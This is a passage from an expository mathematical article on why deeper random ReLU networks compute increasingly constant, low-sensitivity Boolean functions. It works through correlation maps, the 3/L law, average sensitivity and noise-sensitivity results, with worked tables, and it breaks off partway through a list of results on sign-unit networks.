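# How depth drives random ReLU networks toward constant and low-sensitivity functions

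## What a random ReLU network computes on bit strings

An artificial neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights normally start as random numbers, which training then adjusts, so even an untrained network computes some function of its input.

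A random ReLU network with many layers tends to compute a function that gives almost every input the same output, and a small change to the input rarely alters the result. This makes the network a poor starting point for training. It also matters for theories of generalisation (how well a trained network does on data outside its training set), since some of these theories depend on which functions random weights tend to produce. Bit strings are convenient for studying the effect because there are finitely many of a given length, so one can write down the whole function.

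### From weights to truth tables

Take an input x of n bits, each 0 or 1, and a fully connected network, in which every unit of a layer receives the output of every unit in the layer before. It has L hidden layers with N units in each. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, define such a network by a recursion:

h^(1) = W^(0) x + b^(0)

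h^(l+1) = W^(l) ReLU(h^(l)) + b^(l), for l = 1, …, L

f(x) = 1 if h^(L+1) > 0, and f(x) = 0 otherwise.

The W are weight matrices and the b are bias vectors. The final value h^(L+1) is a single real number, and thresholding it at zero gives one bit. In a random ReLU network, the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance σ_w² divided by the number of inputs to the layer, and the biases are independent Gaussians with variance σ_b². Dividing by the number of inputs keeps the sums from growing with layer width.

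Running the network on all 2^n inputs in a fixed order and recording the outputs gives the truth table of f, a string of 2^n bits. With three input bits, the table has eight entries, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible tables. With seven input bits, it has 128 entries, so there are 2^128 possible tables, about 3.4 × 10^38.

One draw of the weights and bias terms therefore yields one truth table, and a great many different draws yield the same one. The prior over functions assigns to each table f the probability P(f) that a random draw of the parameters produces it. ("Prior" is the Bayesian word for a distribution that one holds before seeing data.)

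A natural baseline is a uniform draw of truth tables, where each entry is a fair coin toss and every table has probability 2^(−2^n). For n = 7, a uniformly drawn table has 64 ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, and the chance of an all-zero or all-one table is 2^(−127). By contrast, in 2019 Mingard and colleagues sampled 10^8 random networks with seven input bits and one hidden layer of 64 units, and found functions whose probabilities differed by many orders of magnitude. A function that appeared twice in that sample has an estimated probability of 2 × 10^(−8), nearly 10^31 times its probability under the uniform draw. If the tables had been drawn uniformly, the chance of any repeat among the 10^8 samples would have been about 10^(−23).

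The same paper contains a proof that one hidden layer of 2^(n−1) ReLU units with bias terms (64 units for n = 7) can express every Boolean function of n bits, so a lack of capacity does not explain the unevenness. Random parameters almost never produce the complicated truth tables, even though the network can express them.

Later work is consistent with this picture. *Deep lifts* (2026) credits the early evidence to Valle-Pérez and colleagues and to De Palma and colleagues, both in 2019. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) treats the bias toward simple functions as a recurring finding about overparameterized networks, which have far more parameters than their data seem to require. Mingard and colleagues studied Boolean functions again in 2025, also with fully connected ReLU networks. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), they found that the prior was biased toward functions with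 short descriptions and that their choice of sampling distribution for the parameters had little effect on it.

"Simple" is a loose word, though, and several properties hide under it. Two of them matter most for depth.

### Balance and sensitivity

The first property is how evenly a function splits its inputs. Let T be the number of the 2^n inputs that f maps to 1, and let p = T/2^n be their fraction. The class-balance entropy of f is

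H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 for a constant function and 1 for a function with as many ones as zeros. It depends on the table only through the count of ones and ignores where they sit.

The sensitivity of a Boolean function f depends on which inputs it maps to 1. Diakonikolas, Raghavendra and colleagues (2009) give the standard definitions in *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions*. The sensitivity of f at an input x is the number of single-bit flips of x that change the output. The average sensitivity is the mean of that number over all 2^n inputs, and it ranges from 0 to n. Noise sensitivity at rate ε is the probability that the output changes when each bit of a uniformly random input flips independently with probability ε. For very small ε, at most one bit is likely to flip, so the noise sensitivity is close to ε times the average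 sensitivity.

Three functions of three bits show how these quantities can differ. The constant function f(x) = 0 has average sensitivity 0 because flipping a bit never changes the output. The function f(x) = x₁ has average sensitivity 1 because flipping the first bit always changes the output and flipping either of the others never does. Parity, which returns 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd, has average sensitivity 3, the maximum, because flipping any bit of any input changes the output.

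Majority returns 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1. No single flip changes the outcome at 000 or 111, but two of the three possible flips do at each of the other six inputs. The average over all eight inputs is therefore 6 × 2 / 8 = 1.5. For noise at ε = 0.1, the majority of a unanimous input changes only if at least two bits flip, which has probability 0.028. For an input with a two-to-one split, the majority changes with probability 0.172. Weighting these probabilities by the shares of each kind of input, 1/4 and 3/4, gives 0.136.

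| Function of three bits | T | p | Class-balance entropy | Average sensitivity | Noise sensitivity at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single bit x₁ | 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Majority | 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.136 |
| Parity | 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.244 |

The last three rows have identical T and identical entropy, so a measure of balance cannot distinguish a function that reacts to every bit from one that ignores all but one. The gap between these functions widens with n, since parity has average sensitivity n while a single bit has average sensitivity 1 at any input length. Majority lies between them, and *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) derives a growth rate of √(2n/π) for it. *Influence as soft sparsity* (Biau, 2026) uses the single bit and majority as examples in a statistical setting, and also gives 1 for the single bit and growth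 of order √n for majority. A uniformly drawn table has expected average sensitivity n/2, because each neighbour of an input has an even chance of having the other label.

Near-constancy and low sensitivity are therefore different but related properties, and a constant function has both. O'Donnell's notes include the Poincaré inequality for bit strings, 4p(1 − p) ≤ average sensitivity. A balanced function must therefore have average sensitivity at least 1, and a function that returns one input bit has exactly 1. A function with average sensitivity 0.1 must have p below 0.026 or above 0.974. A small p also limits average sensitivity. Each input that f maps to 1 has only n neighbours, so the average sensitivity is at most 2np. For example, a truth table for n = 7 with a single 1 among its 128 entries has average sensitivity 14/128, or about 0.11.

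If random networks have low sensitivity, say around 1, they may be nearly constant or may just depend on a few bits. Only a sensitivity well below 1 implies that they are nearly constant.

### The starting point without hidden layers

The baseline for judging the effect of depth is a network with no hidden layers (L = 0). This is a perceptron, which computes the weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩ and returns 1 if the sum is positive. Mingard and colleagues proved that if there is no bias term and the distribution of the weights does not change when any weight switches sign, then T is uniform, so every value from 0 to 2^n − 1 has probability 2^(−n). Gaussian weights satisfy the sign condition, and so do weights uniform on an interval centered at zero.

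Their proof draws the weights in two steps, first the absolute values a₁, …, a_n and then the signs. Each of the 2^n sign patterns is equally likely, so it is enough to show that different sign patterns always give different values of T when the absolute values are fixed.

Let P be the set of positions with a positive sign, and let s be the sum of the a_i over P. Treat an input x as the set of positions where it has a 1, and pair it with the set y of positions that belong to exactly one of x and P. The sum of the a_i over y is s − ⟨w, x⟩, because going from P to y removes the positions that x shares with P and adds the positions of x outside P. Hence ⟨w, x⟩ is positive exactly when the sum over y is smaller than s. The pairing is one-to-one, so T equals the number of subsets whose sum is smaller than s, which is the rank of s among all 2^n subset sums, counting from 0. Ties have probability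 zero for weights with a continuous distribution, so as P runs through all subsets, the rank takes each value from 0 to 2^n − 1 exactly once.

We can check this by hand for n = 2. Suppose the weights have absolute values a₁ < a₂. If both weights are negative, no input has a positive sum, so T = 0. With signs (+, −), only 10 has a positive sum, since a₁ − a₂ is negative, so T = 1. With signs (−, +), 01 and 11 have positive sums, so T = 2. If both weights are positive, every input except 00 has a positive sum, so T = 3. Each case has probability 1/4, whereas a uniform draw from the 16 truth tables would give T = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16.

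The value T = 2^n never occurs, because the all-zero input has weighted sum zero and the threshold maps it to 0. With inputs in {−1, 1}^n instead of {0, 1}^n and no bias term, the same perceptron always has T = 2^(n−1), because opposite inputs have opposite sums.

A uniform T strongly favors some individual functions. At n = 7 the constant function has probability 1/128, against 2^(−128) when tables are drawn uniformly. The seven functions that a perceptron can produce with T = 1 share another 1/128, while a very large number of functions with T = 64 share the same amount. A typical draw is still not close to constant, because more than half of the probability lies on tables with T between 32 and 96. The entropy averages about 0.72 under a uniform T, compared with 0.99 for uniformly drawn tables, and p falls below 5% or above 95% in 13 of the 128 equally likely cases. A random perceptron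 is thus lopsided much more often than a uniformly drawn table, but it is usually far from constant. The collapse toward constant functions, in which most of the total probability moves to the two ends of the range of T, needs hidden layers or large bias terms.

### Very wide networks

No such exact count is available once there are ReLU layers, so the theory relies on the infinite-width limit, in which N grows while L stays fixed. Given the outputs of one hidden layer for two inputs x and x′, a unit in the next layer sums them with fresh Gaussian weights, so its values on x and x′ are jointly Gaussian, with covariance σ_b² + (σ_w²/N) Σ_j ReLU(h_j(x)) ReLU(h_j(x′)), where j runs over the N units. As N grows, this average over units converges to the same fixed number for practically every draw of the weights. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that the final values h^(L+1) on all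 2^n inputs are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and that a deterministic recursion gives their covariances. Several groups proved versions of this in 2018 and 2019, although *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the link between random networks and Gaussian processes is older than the debate about simplicity. The truth table is the pattern of signs in one Gaussian vector with 2^n components, so the prior over functions depends only on the correlations between components. If two inputs have final values with correlation ρ, their outputs differ with probability arccos(ρ)/π, which O'Donnell's notes prove as Sheppard's formula. This probability is one half at ρ = 0, as in a coin-toss table, and zero at ρ = 1.

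## How each ReLU layer draws two inputs together

In the infinite-width limit, the prior over functions depends only on the correlations between the final values on different inputs. Depth therefore affects the prior only through how each ReLU layer changes the correlation between two inputs. Without bias terms (σ_b = 0), every layer changes it by the same formula. A later section covers bias terms, which alter the formula.

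*Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2022) states the covariance recursion behind this formula with bias terms and for a wide class of activation functions.

### The correlation map

For two nonzero inputs x and x′, a unit's pre-ReLU values in a given layer are Gaussian with mean zero over random draws of the weights. We can write these values as √q G and √q′ G′, where q and q′ are their variances and G and G′ are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ.

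Since ReLU(√q G) = √q ReLU(G), the variances factor out. A unit in the next layer has covariance σ_w² √(qq′) E[ReLU(G) ReLU(G′)] between its values on the two inputs. Its variances are σ_w² q/2 and σ_w² q′/2, because the ReLU keeps half of a Gaussian's mean square. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the new correlation:

ρ′ = 2 E[ReLU(G) ReLU(G′)]

The weight scale σ_w has cancelled, along with q and q′. At any width, the scale also doesn't affect the sign of an individual network's final value, because multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive number multiplies the final value by the same number. Mingard and colleagues note the same for a perceptron without a bias term.

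The average is easiest to compute geometrically, in the plane. Let r be the distance from the origin and φ the direction of a random point whose two coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. The direction is uniform on the circle and independent of r, and E[r²] = 2. Let θ = arccos ρ, G = r cos φ and G′ = r cos(φ − θ). Then G and G′ are the point's coordinates along two axes at angle θ to each other, so each is a standard Gaussian and their correlation is cos θ = ρ, as required.

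G is positive on half of the circle, and G′ is positive on the same half turned by θ. The two halves overlap in an arc of length π − θ, so both values are positive with probability (π − θ)/(2π). Both are negative with the same probability. What remains is the chance that the signs differ:

P(different signs) = θ/π

This is Sheppard's formula again, now for a hidden unit. For the ReLU average, integrate over the arc where both values are positive:

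E[ReLU(G) ReLU(G′)] = (E[r²]/2π) ∫ cos φ cos(φ − θ) dφ, with φ running from θ − π/2 to π/2

The product of cosines equals half of cos θ + cos(2φ − θ). Over the arc, cos θ integrates to (π − θ) cos θ and cos(2φ − θ) integrates to sin θ. The average is therefore [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/(2π), and doubling it gives the correlation map:

ρ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π = [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) ρ]/π

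Cho and Saul (2009) derived this expression by a different method in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*. They wanted similarity measures for support vector machines that would mimic a large neural network, and composed the formula with itself to mimic several layers. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Jakub and Nica, 2023) gets the same average using Gaussian integration by parts. *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) differentiates the average twice with respect to ρ and then integrates back.

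The starting value ρ₀ is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. For bit strings, it equals the number of positions where both have a 1, divided by the square root of the product of their total numbers of 1s. The strings 1100000 and 0011000 share no 1s, so they start at ρ₀ = 0. Two long random strings of length n have about n/2 1s each and share about n/4, so they start near 1/2. A network with L hidden layers applies the map L times, and the result is the correlation between the two final values.

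### Why the correlation rises

The product GG′ is positive when the signs agree and negative when they differ. Its average is ρ. The cases where both are positive contribute ρ′/2 to this average, by the formula for ρ′ above. By symmetry, the cases where both are negative contribute another ρ′/2. So ρ equals ρ′ minus the average size of the product in the cases where the signs differ, or, the other way round:

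ρ′ = ρ + (average of |GG′|, counting only units where the signs differ) = ρ + (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π

When a unit's values for the two inputs have opposite signs, their product is negative and lowers the covariance. The ReLU sets one of the two values to zero, which removes this negative product from the next layer's covariance and raises the correlation. The ReLU also zeroes units where both values are negative, but this doesn't change the correlation because it halves both the variances and the covariance from units whose values have the same sign.

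The added term is positive whenever the signs can differ, that is, when ρ < 1. So ρ′ > ρ everywhere on [−1, 1), and ρ′ = ρ only at 1. The correlation of a pair rises from layer to layer but cannot exceed 1, so it converges to a fixed point of the map, and the only fixed point is 1.

The rise in correlation also follows from the positive mean of the ReLU outputs. The outputs are never negative, and for a standard Gaussian input their mean is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. In a wide layer, the vector of outputs for any one input therefore has a component along the all-ones direction, which accounts for about (1/(2π))/(1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.318 of its squared length. The next layer sums the outputs with random weights without first subtracting the mean, so this component is kept. Two inputs whose signals are independent (ρ = 0) share it, which gives them a correlation of about 0.318 in the next layer.

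For positively correlated inputs, the rise in correlation is due entirely to the mean output that the two inputs share. If each unit subtracted its mean output, the new correlation would be (ρ′ − 1/π)/(1 − 1/π). This equals ρ at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 and lies below ρ in between, because ρ′ is a convex function of ρ. At ρ = 0.5, for example, the ordinary map gives 0.609 and the centred one gives 0.426. Repeated centred layers would push the pair apart, toward correlation 0.

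A positive mean does not guarantee complete collapse for other activations, though. Units that output 1 when their input is positive and 0 otherwise also never have negative outputs, so their mean is positive. Their map, which Cho and Saul's paper also contains, is ρ′ = 1 − θ/π. It raises ρ from 0 to 0.5 in one layer, more than the ReLU map does. But repeated layers bring ρ to a fixed point near 0.79, where the final values still have different signs 21% of the time, however deep the network. The step function jumps at zero, so two nearly identical signals on either side of zero produce outputs that differ by 1, whereas the ReLU is continuous there and gives them nearly equal outputs.

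*Activation function design for deep networks* (2021) covers the general case. A correlation of 1 is a fixed point of the correlation map for any activation function, but whether it is stable and whether other fixed points exist depend on the function, σ_w and σ_b. For example, Hayou and colleagues describe a "chaotic" regime for tanh units with large weights, in which all pairs of inputs settle at the same correlation below 1.

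The map changes ρ most at ρ = −1, where θ = π and ρ′ = 0. Bit strings written with 0 and 1 never start there, but every string in {−1, 1}^n has an exact opposite. A perceptron without a bias term always gives opposite inputs different outputs. In a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, a first-layer unit that is positive on x is negative on −x, so no ReLU unit is active on both inputs. The two sums in the next layer therefore use disjoint sets of weights and are independent, so the outputs differ with probability 1/2.

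### Five layers from a right angle

Start with a pair at ρ₀ = 0, such as the two strings above. The first layer gives 1/π ≈ 0.318, as already found. For the second, θ = arccos 0.318 = 1.247 and sin θ = 0.948, so the map gives (0.948 + 1.895 × 0.318)/π = 0.494. Continuing in the same way:

| Hidden layers L | Correlation ρ | Angle θ | Chance of different outputs, θ/π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° | 0.500 |
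| 1 | 0.318 | 71.4° | 0.397 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 60.4° | 0.336 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 52.8° | 0.293 |
| 4 | 0.681 | 47.1° | 0.262 |
| 5 | 0.736 | 42.6° | 0.237 |

The first layer lowers the chance of disagreement by 0.103, and the fifth lowers it by only 0.025. A typical pair of long random strings starts near ρ = 1/2, about two layers further along in this sequence.

After five layers, the pair's correlation is fairly high, but the outputs still have different signs almost a quarter of the time. The chance of different signs depends on the angle θ, which falls much more slowly than 1 − ρ. Near ρ = 1, 1 − ρ is about θ²/2, so a correlation of 0.99 still corresponds to an angle of 8° and a 4.5% chance of different signs.

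### The three-over-L law

Later layers draw the inputs together only slightly because the added term in the map is of order θ³ when θ is small. This term comes only from units where G and G′ have different signs, which are a fraction θ/π of the total. For small θ, the signs can differ only if both values are close to zero, so G and G′ are themselves of order θ on these units. Expanding (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π gives θ³/(3π) to leading order.

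Replace 1 − ρ by θ²/2 on both sides of the map. Then θ′²/2 ≈ θ²/2 − θ³/(3π), which is

θ′² ≈ θ² (1 − 2θ/(3π))

Each layer shrinks the squared angle by a fraction proportional to the angle itself, so the shrinking slows down as the pair gets closer. To add up the effect of many layers, take the reciprocal of the square root. For small θ it gives

1/θ′ ≈ 1/θ + 1/(3π)

Every layer adds the same constant to 1/θ, and after L layers

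1/θ_L ≈ 1/θ₀ + L/(3π)

For large L the starting angle stops mattering, θ_L ≈ 3π/L, and the chance that the two outputs differ is θ_L/π ≈ 3/L. If the starting angle is 90°, then keeping the term 1/θ₀ changes this to 3/(L + 6). Numerical iteration of the exact map shows how good these approximations are for that pair:

| Hidden layers L | Exact map | 3/(L + 6) | 3/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.163 | 0.188 | 0.300 |
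| 20 | 0.103 | 0.115 | 0.150 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.030 |

The 3/L law gives nearly twice the true value at ten layers and is still about 11% too high at a hundred. The gap arises because, at the next order of the expansion, the denominator grows like L + 1.5 ln L plus a constant, which is about 4.4 for this pair. The law is correct in the limit, but convergence is slow, so for networks of ordinary depth it is better to iterate the map.

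The chance that two inputs get different outputs falls only as a power law in depth, so doubling the depth roughly halves it. For a pair that starts at a right angle, it takes about 290 layers to bring the chance below 1%. The effect of the starting angle also fades slowly. With no hidden layers, the chance is 5.6% for a pair that starts 10° apart and 50% for the right-angle pair. After 100 layers, the chances are 1.9% and 2.7%, respectively.

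In many other settings the approach to 1 is exponential. If the slope of the correlation map at ρ = 1 is some number χ below 1, each layer multiplies the remaining gap 1 − ρ by about χ. Hayou and colleagues credit Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) with this analysis. It attaches to each network a depth scale, the number of layers over which the gap shrinks by a constant factor, and the scale becomes infinite at χ = 1, the "edge of chaos". The slope of the ReLU map is 1 − θ/π, which is exactly 1 at θ = 0. A ReLU network without bias terms therefore has no exponential rate in the infinite-width limit, whatever its weight scale. (Hayou and colleagues place the edge for ReLU at the single point σ_b = 0, σ_w² = 2, because they also require the size of the signal to stay bounded and not to fade away.)

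The same 2019 paper proves that 1 − ρ_L ~ 9π²/(2L²). Since 1 − ρ is about θ²/2, this is equivalent to θ_L ≈ 3π/L. The proof follows the route above but uses ρ instead of θ. It expands the map near 1 as ρ′ ≈ ρ + (2√2/3π)(1 − ρ)^(3/2) and shows that (1 − ρ)^(−1/2) grows by a constant per layer. Jakub and Nica list Schoenholz and colleagues, Hayou and colleagues, Roberts and colleagues (2022) and Hanin as the earlier works with the 1/L angle, and they identify the small-angle rule with a proposition of Hanin's. Their own work is on finite-width networks, where the angle shrinks faster than the infinite-width map predicts.

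*Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) attributes the power 3/2 to the kink of the ReLU at zero. For a broad class of smooth activation functions, including tanh, Hayou and colleagues proved that on the edge of chaos the gap 1 − ρ falls only like 1/L, so the angle falls like 1/√L. They count this as an advantage, since a deep network then keeps its inputs apart for longer. The collapse under ReLU is much slower than exponential, but faster than under these smooth functions with the right weight scale.

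Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the collapse by a constant factor. In the version that Hayou and colleagues analyse, each layer moves the correlation only part of the way from ρ to ρ′. When σ_w² = 2, it moves halfway, so the law becomes roughly 6/L instead of 3/L.

### From pairs to whole truth tables

If a network maps a fraction p of its inputs to 1, two inputs drawn at random get different outputs with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over networks, this probability equals the average of θ_L/π over pairs of inputs, excluding the all-zero string, which always gets output 0 when there are no bias terms. Each added layer lowers θ_L for every pair of different strings, so the average of 2p(1 − p) falls and the outputs become less balanced on average. Mingard and colleagues proved the corresponding result for class-balance entropy. In the infinite-width limit,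 adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias toward low entropy for any set of inputs.

The map also gives a crude lower bound on the share of networks that give nearly all inputs the same output. Strings of zeros and ones never start with a negative correlation, and the map is increasing, so no pair has a higher chance of disagreement than a pair that starts at a right angle. At L = 100 the average of 2p(1 − p) is therefore at most 0.027. A network with p between 5% and 95% has 2p(1 − p) of at least 0.095, so such networks make up at most 0.027/0.095, or about 28%, of all draws. So at least about 72% of random networks with 100 hidden layers give more than 95% of their inputs the same output, compared with about 10% for the perceptron with n = 7. At 20 layers the same argument gives no bound, because the average can be as high as 0.103, which is more than 0.095. The true share at either depth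 is probably higher than this method can establish, since most pairs of strings start at an angle well below 90 degrees.

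## How often a flipped input bit changes the output

Average sensitivity depends only on pairs of neighbours, bit strings that differ in one position. A string of n bits has n neighbours, so in the infinite-width limit the average sensitivity, averaged over random draws of the weights, is nθ_L/π, where θ_L is the angle between neighbours after L layers. Computing θ_L requires the angle between neighbours at the input.

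### Average sensitivity layer by layer

It helps to write the bits as −1 and 1. Every string then has length √n, and flipping one bit lowers the inner product of a string with itself from n to n − 2, so all neighbours start at ρ₀ = 1 − 2/n. For n = 7 this is 5/7, an angle of 44.4°. With no hidden layers, a flipped bit changes the output with probability 0.247, and the average sensitivity is 7 × 0.247 = 1.73. One hidden layer raises the correlation to 0.761, which lowers the probability to 0.225 and the average sensitivity to 1.57. Iterating the map further, and doing the same for longer strings, gives these values (784 is the number of pixels in an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits):

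| Hidden layers L | n = 7 | n = 100 | n = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 6.38 | 17.8 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 6.24 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 5.23 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 3.05 | 12.9 |
| Uniformly drawn table | 3.5 | 50 | 392 |

Even without hidden layers, the values for long strings are far below those of a uniformly drawn table, and ten layers lower them only slightly. The small-angle rule from the last section explains why. The starting angle is 2 arcsin(1/√n), or about 2/√n for large n, so 1/θ₀ is about √n/2. Each layer adds about 1/(3π) to 1/θ. The probability that a flipped bit changes the output is therefore about

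(1/π) / (√n/2 + L/(3π))

For n = 7 this formula gives average sensitivities of 0.94 at ten layers and 0.34 at fifty, within about 5% of the exact values. The formula is more accurate for larger n.

The two terms in the denominator are equal when L = (3π/2)√n, or about 4.7√n. At that depth the flip probability is half its value without hidden layers. The formula gives a depth of 12.5 layers for n = 7, 47 for n = 100 and 132 for n = 784, while the exact map halves the probability after 11, 46 and 131 layers. In much shallower networks, the main reason a flipped bit rarely changes the output is that the two inputs are already almost identical. With 784 input bits, for example, a flip changes the output of a perceptron 2.3% of the time and that of a network with ten hidden layers 2.1% of the time.

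If bits are written as 0 and 1 instead of ±1, two neighbours with about n/2 ones start closer together, at an angle near √(2/n), which raises the threshold to about 6.7√n layers. The threshold falls as more bits flip. With ±1 bits, if h bits flip and h is much smaller than n, the starting angle is about 2√(h/n) and the threshold is about 4.7√(n/h) layers. If a tenth of the bits flip, the threshold is about 15 layers at any string length.

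A very deep network is nearly constant, but because of this difference, the few inputs that get the minority output are less clustered than in a shallow network. Average sensitivity alone does not show this. For n = 100 and no hidden layers, two neighbours disagree about an eighth as often as two random strings, which start near a right angle (0.064 against 0.5). The ratio rises to about a third at 10 layers, three fifths at 50 and three quarters at 100, where the probabilities are 0.020 and 0.027.

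Most networks can also be nearly constant while the average sensitivity is above 1. At n = 100 and L = 100, the average sensitivity is about 2, but by the bound in the last section, at least 72% of networks with 0/1 inputs give the same output on more than 95% of their inputs. The average falls below 1 at about 250 layers for n = 100, and at close to 3n layers for long strings.

### The nearest string with the other output

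Average sensitivity describes a randomly chosen flip. One can also ask how many bits someone must flip, choosing them as well as possible, to change the output. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, answered this for wide networks. They assume inputs in {−1, 1}^n, Gaussian weights and bias terms, the infinite-width limit, and a fixed number of hidden layers while n grows. They proved that the average Hamming distance (the number of differing bits) from a given string to the closest string with a different output is at least

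√(n/(2π ln n))

For a uniformly drawn truth table that distance is about 1, because half of the n neighbours already have the other output.

The proof estimates the expected number of strings at distance h from a fixed string x that have the opposite output. Let z be the size of x's final value, measured in standard deviations. Given x's final value, the final value of a string y at distance h is Gaussian and has the opposite sign with probability roughly exp(−nz²/(8F′(1)h)). Here F(ρ₀) is the correlation between the two final values as a function of the starting correlation, and F′(1) is its slope at ρ₀ = 1. The number of strings at distance h is the binomial coefficient, roughly exp(h ln(n/h)). Setting h = a√(n/ln n) makes both exponents proportional to √(n ln n), and they balance at a = z/(2√F′(1)). The expected number of strings with the opposite output goes to zero for smaller a and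 to infinity for larger a. Since the average of z is √(2/π), the average distance to the nearest such string is √(n/(2πF′(1) ln n)). For ReLU networks, F′(1) is at most 1.

Only the lower bound follows from this argument. The expected number of such strings can go to infinity even if a typical network has none, since a few networks could have a huge number of them. The evidence that the distance is approximately equal to the formula is experimental. In 2018 De Palma and colleagues drew random networks with two hidden layers of n units, no bias terms and σ_w² = 2. For each n they took 1,000 networks and one random string per network, and flipped the most effective bit at each step until the output changed. On networks small enough for an exhaustive search, this greedy search gave distances consistent with the exhaustive ones. The fitted constant was 0.405, about 1.5% above the predicted 1/√(2π)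 ≈ 0.399, and the scaling held from about n = 100.

The formula can be derived from a perceptron, which has no hidden layers. Suppose its n weights are Gaussian with variance 1/n, so the weighted sum has standard deviation 1, and let z be the size of the sum for a given input. Flipping bit i changes the sum by 2|w_i|, so the quickest way to reach zero is to flip the bits with the largest weights among those that push the sum toward zero. The largest √n or so of the weights have a typical size of about √(ln n/n). Flipping one of these bits moves the sum by about 2√(ln n/n), so reaching zero takes about (z/2)√(n/ln n) flips. The distance is the same, including the constant, for a network with any fixed number of ReLU layers and no bias terms.

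The constant does not change with depth because F′(1) = 1 at every depth when there are no bias terms. Extra layers affect only the next term of the expansion, which vanishes as n grows with L fixed. At finite n, the effect of two hidden layers is small. For two strings four flips apart with n = 784, two layers reduce the angle by about 3%, so an experiment with two layers is a weak test of the effect of depth.

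With bias terms, F′(1) falls with depth, so the distance grows. For σ_w² = 2 and σ_b = 1, the recursion in the paper simplifies to F′(1) = 2/(L + 3), so with ten hidden layers the distance is about 2.5 times as large as without bias terms. For tanh units, some choices of σ_w and σ_b make F′(1) grow exponentially with depth, so the distance shrinks.

The same paper also reports on 400 two-layer networks trained to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with each pixel turned into one bit. After training, the average distance from a random string to a change of output was close to the predicted 4.33 bits. Correctly classified training and test images were much further from a change. The average was 10.5 bits for correctly classified test images and 2.3 bits for misclassified ones.

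### Random flips

De Palma and colleagues start from an n-bit string, flip its bits one at a time in random order, and count the flips until the output first changes. The expected number of flips is at least t₀n, where the constant t₀ > 0 depends on the network's depth and variances but not on n. For a function whose output table is drawn uniformly at random, the expected number is about 2.

The proof treats the final values along this path as samples of a random curve. The correlation between the final values after i and j steps is F(1 − 2|i − j|/n), which depends only on the fractions i/n and j/n, so a single Gaussian random curve on the interval from 0 to 1 describes the paths for every n. With probability one, this curve is continuous and does not start at zero, so it keeps its initial sign for some positive length. The average of that length is t₀.

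The paper roughly estimates the number of steps at n/4. Each flip changes the final value by a Gaussian amount with variance 4F′(1)/n, in units where the final value has variance 1. If the changes were independent, their total variance would reach 1 after n/(4F′(1)) steps, which is at least n/4. In the simulations, again with two hidden layers, the number was about 0.33n.

Without bias terms, t₀ depends on depth, unlike the constant for the nearest string, because a path of random flips crosses large distances. Adding a ReLU layer raises the correlation between any two points on the path. By Slepian's inequality, a standard comparison result for Gaussian variables, the curve is then more likely to keep its sign over any given stretch, so adding layers cannot lower t₀.

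Chosen flips are much more effective than random ones because their effects add up in one direction. After h random flips, the final value has moved by about 2√(h/n), since most of the changes cancel. After h well-chosen flips, it has moved by about 2h√(ln n/n). For n = 784, changing the output takes about 260 random flips, using the simulated constant, or about four chosen ones.

### Noise in networks with sign units

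Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023), in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, proved that random networks become extremely sensitive as their depth grows if their hidden units have no bias terms and compute the sign function, which returns −1 or 1. This is the opposite of the result calculated above, but the theorems do not cover ReLU.

In the paper, "noise sensitive" and "noise stable" are properties of a sequence of functions, one for each n, not the number defined earlier. Let ω be a random string, and let ω^ε be the string obtained by flipping each bit of ω with probability ε. A sequence is noise sensitive if, for every fixed ε > 0, the covariance between f(ω) and f(ω^ε) goes to 0 as n grows. It is noise stable if the probability that f(ω) and f(ω^ε) differ goes to 0 as ε goes to 0, uniformly in n. Parity is noise sensitive and majority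 is noise stable.

For random networks, the definitions also depend on when the weights are drawn. In the *annealed* version, the covariance is over the weights, the input and the noise together. The *quenched* version draws the weights first and requires the resulting function to have a small covariance with probability close to 1. The annealed covariance equals the average covariance within a network plus the variance, across networks, of the average output. Jonasson and colleagues use this identity to prove that annealed noise sensitivity is equivalent to quenched noise sensitivity together with a vanishing variance of the average output. For noise stability, the annealed and quenched versions are equivalent.

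The variance term matters for networks that collapse. Suppose half of all draws gave the constant function 1 and the other half gave −1. Each function would have covariance 0 with its noisy version, so the collection would be quenched noise sensitive. But noise never changes a constant output, so the collection would also be noise stable, and its annealed covariance would be 1. Random ReLU networks without bias terms approach this situation as L grows in the infinite-width limit, so a quenched covariance near 0 does not by itself mean that their outputs react to noise.

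For fully connected sign networks with n units in every layer and independent Gaussian weights, the main results are as follows.

- If the depth stays bounded as n grows and the final readout (the function that turns the last layer into one output) is noise stable, the network is noise stable.
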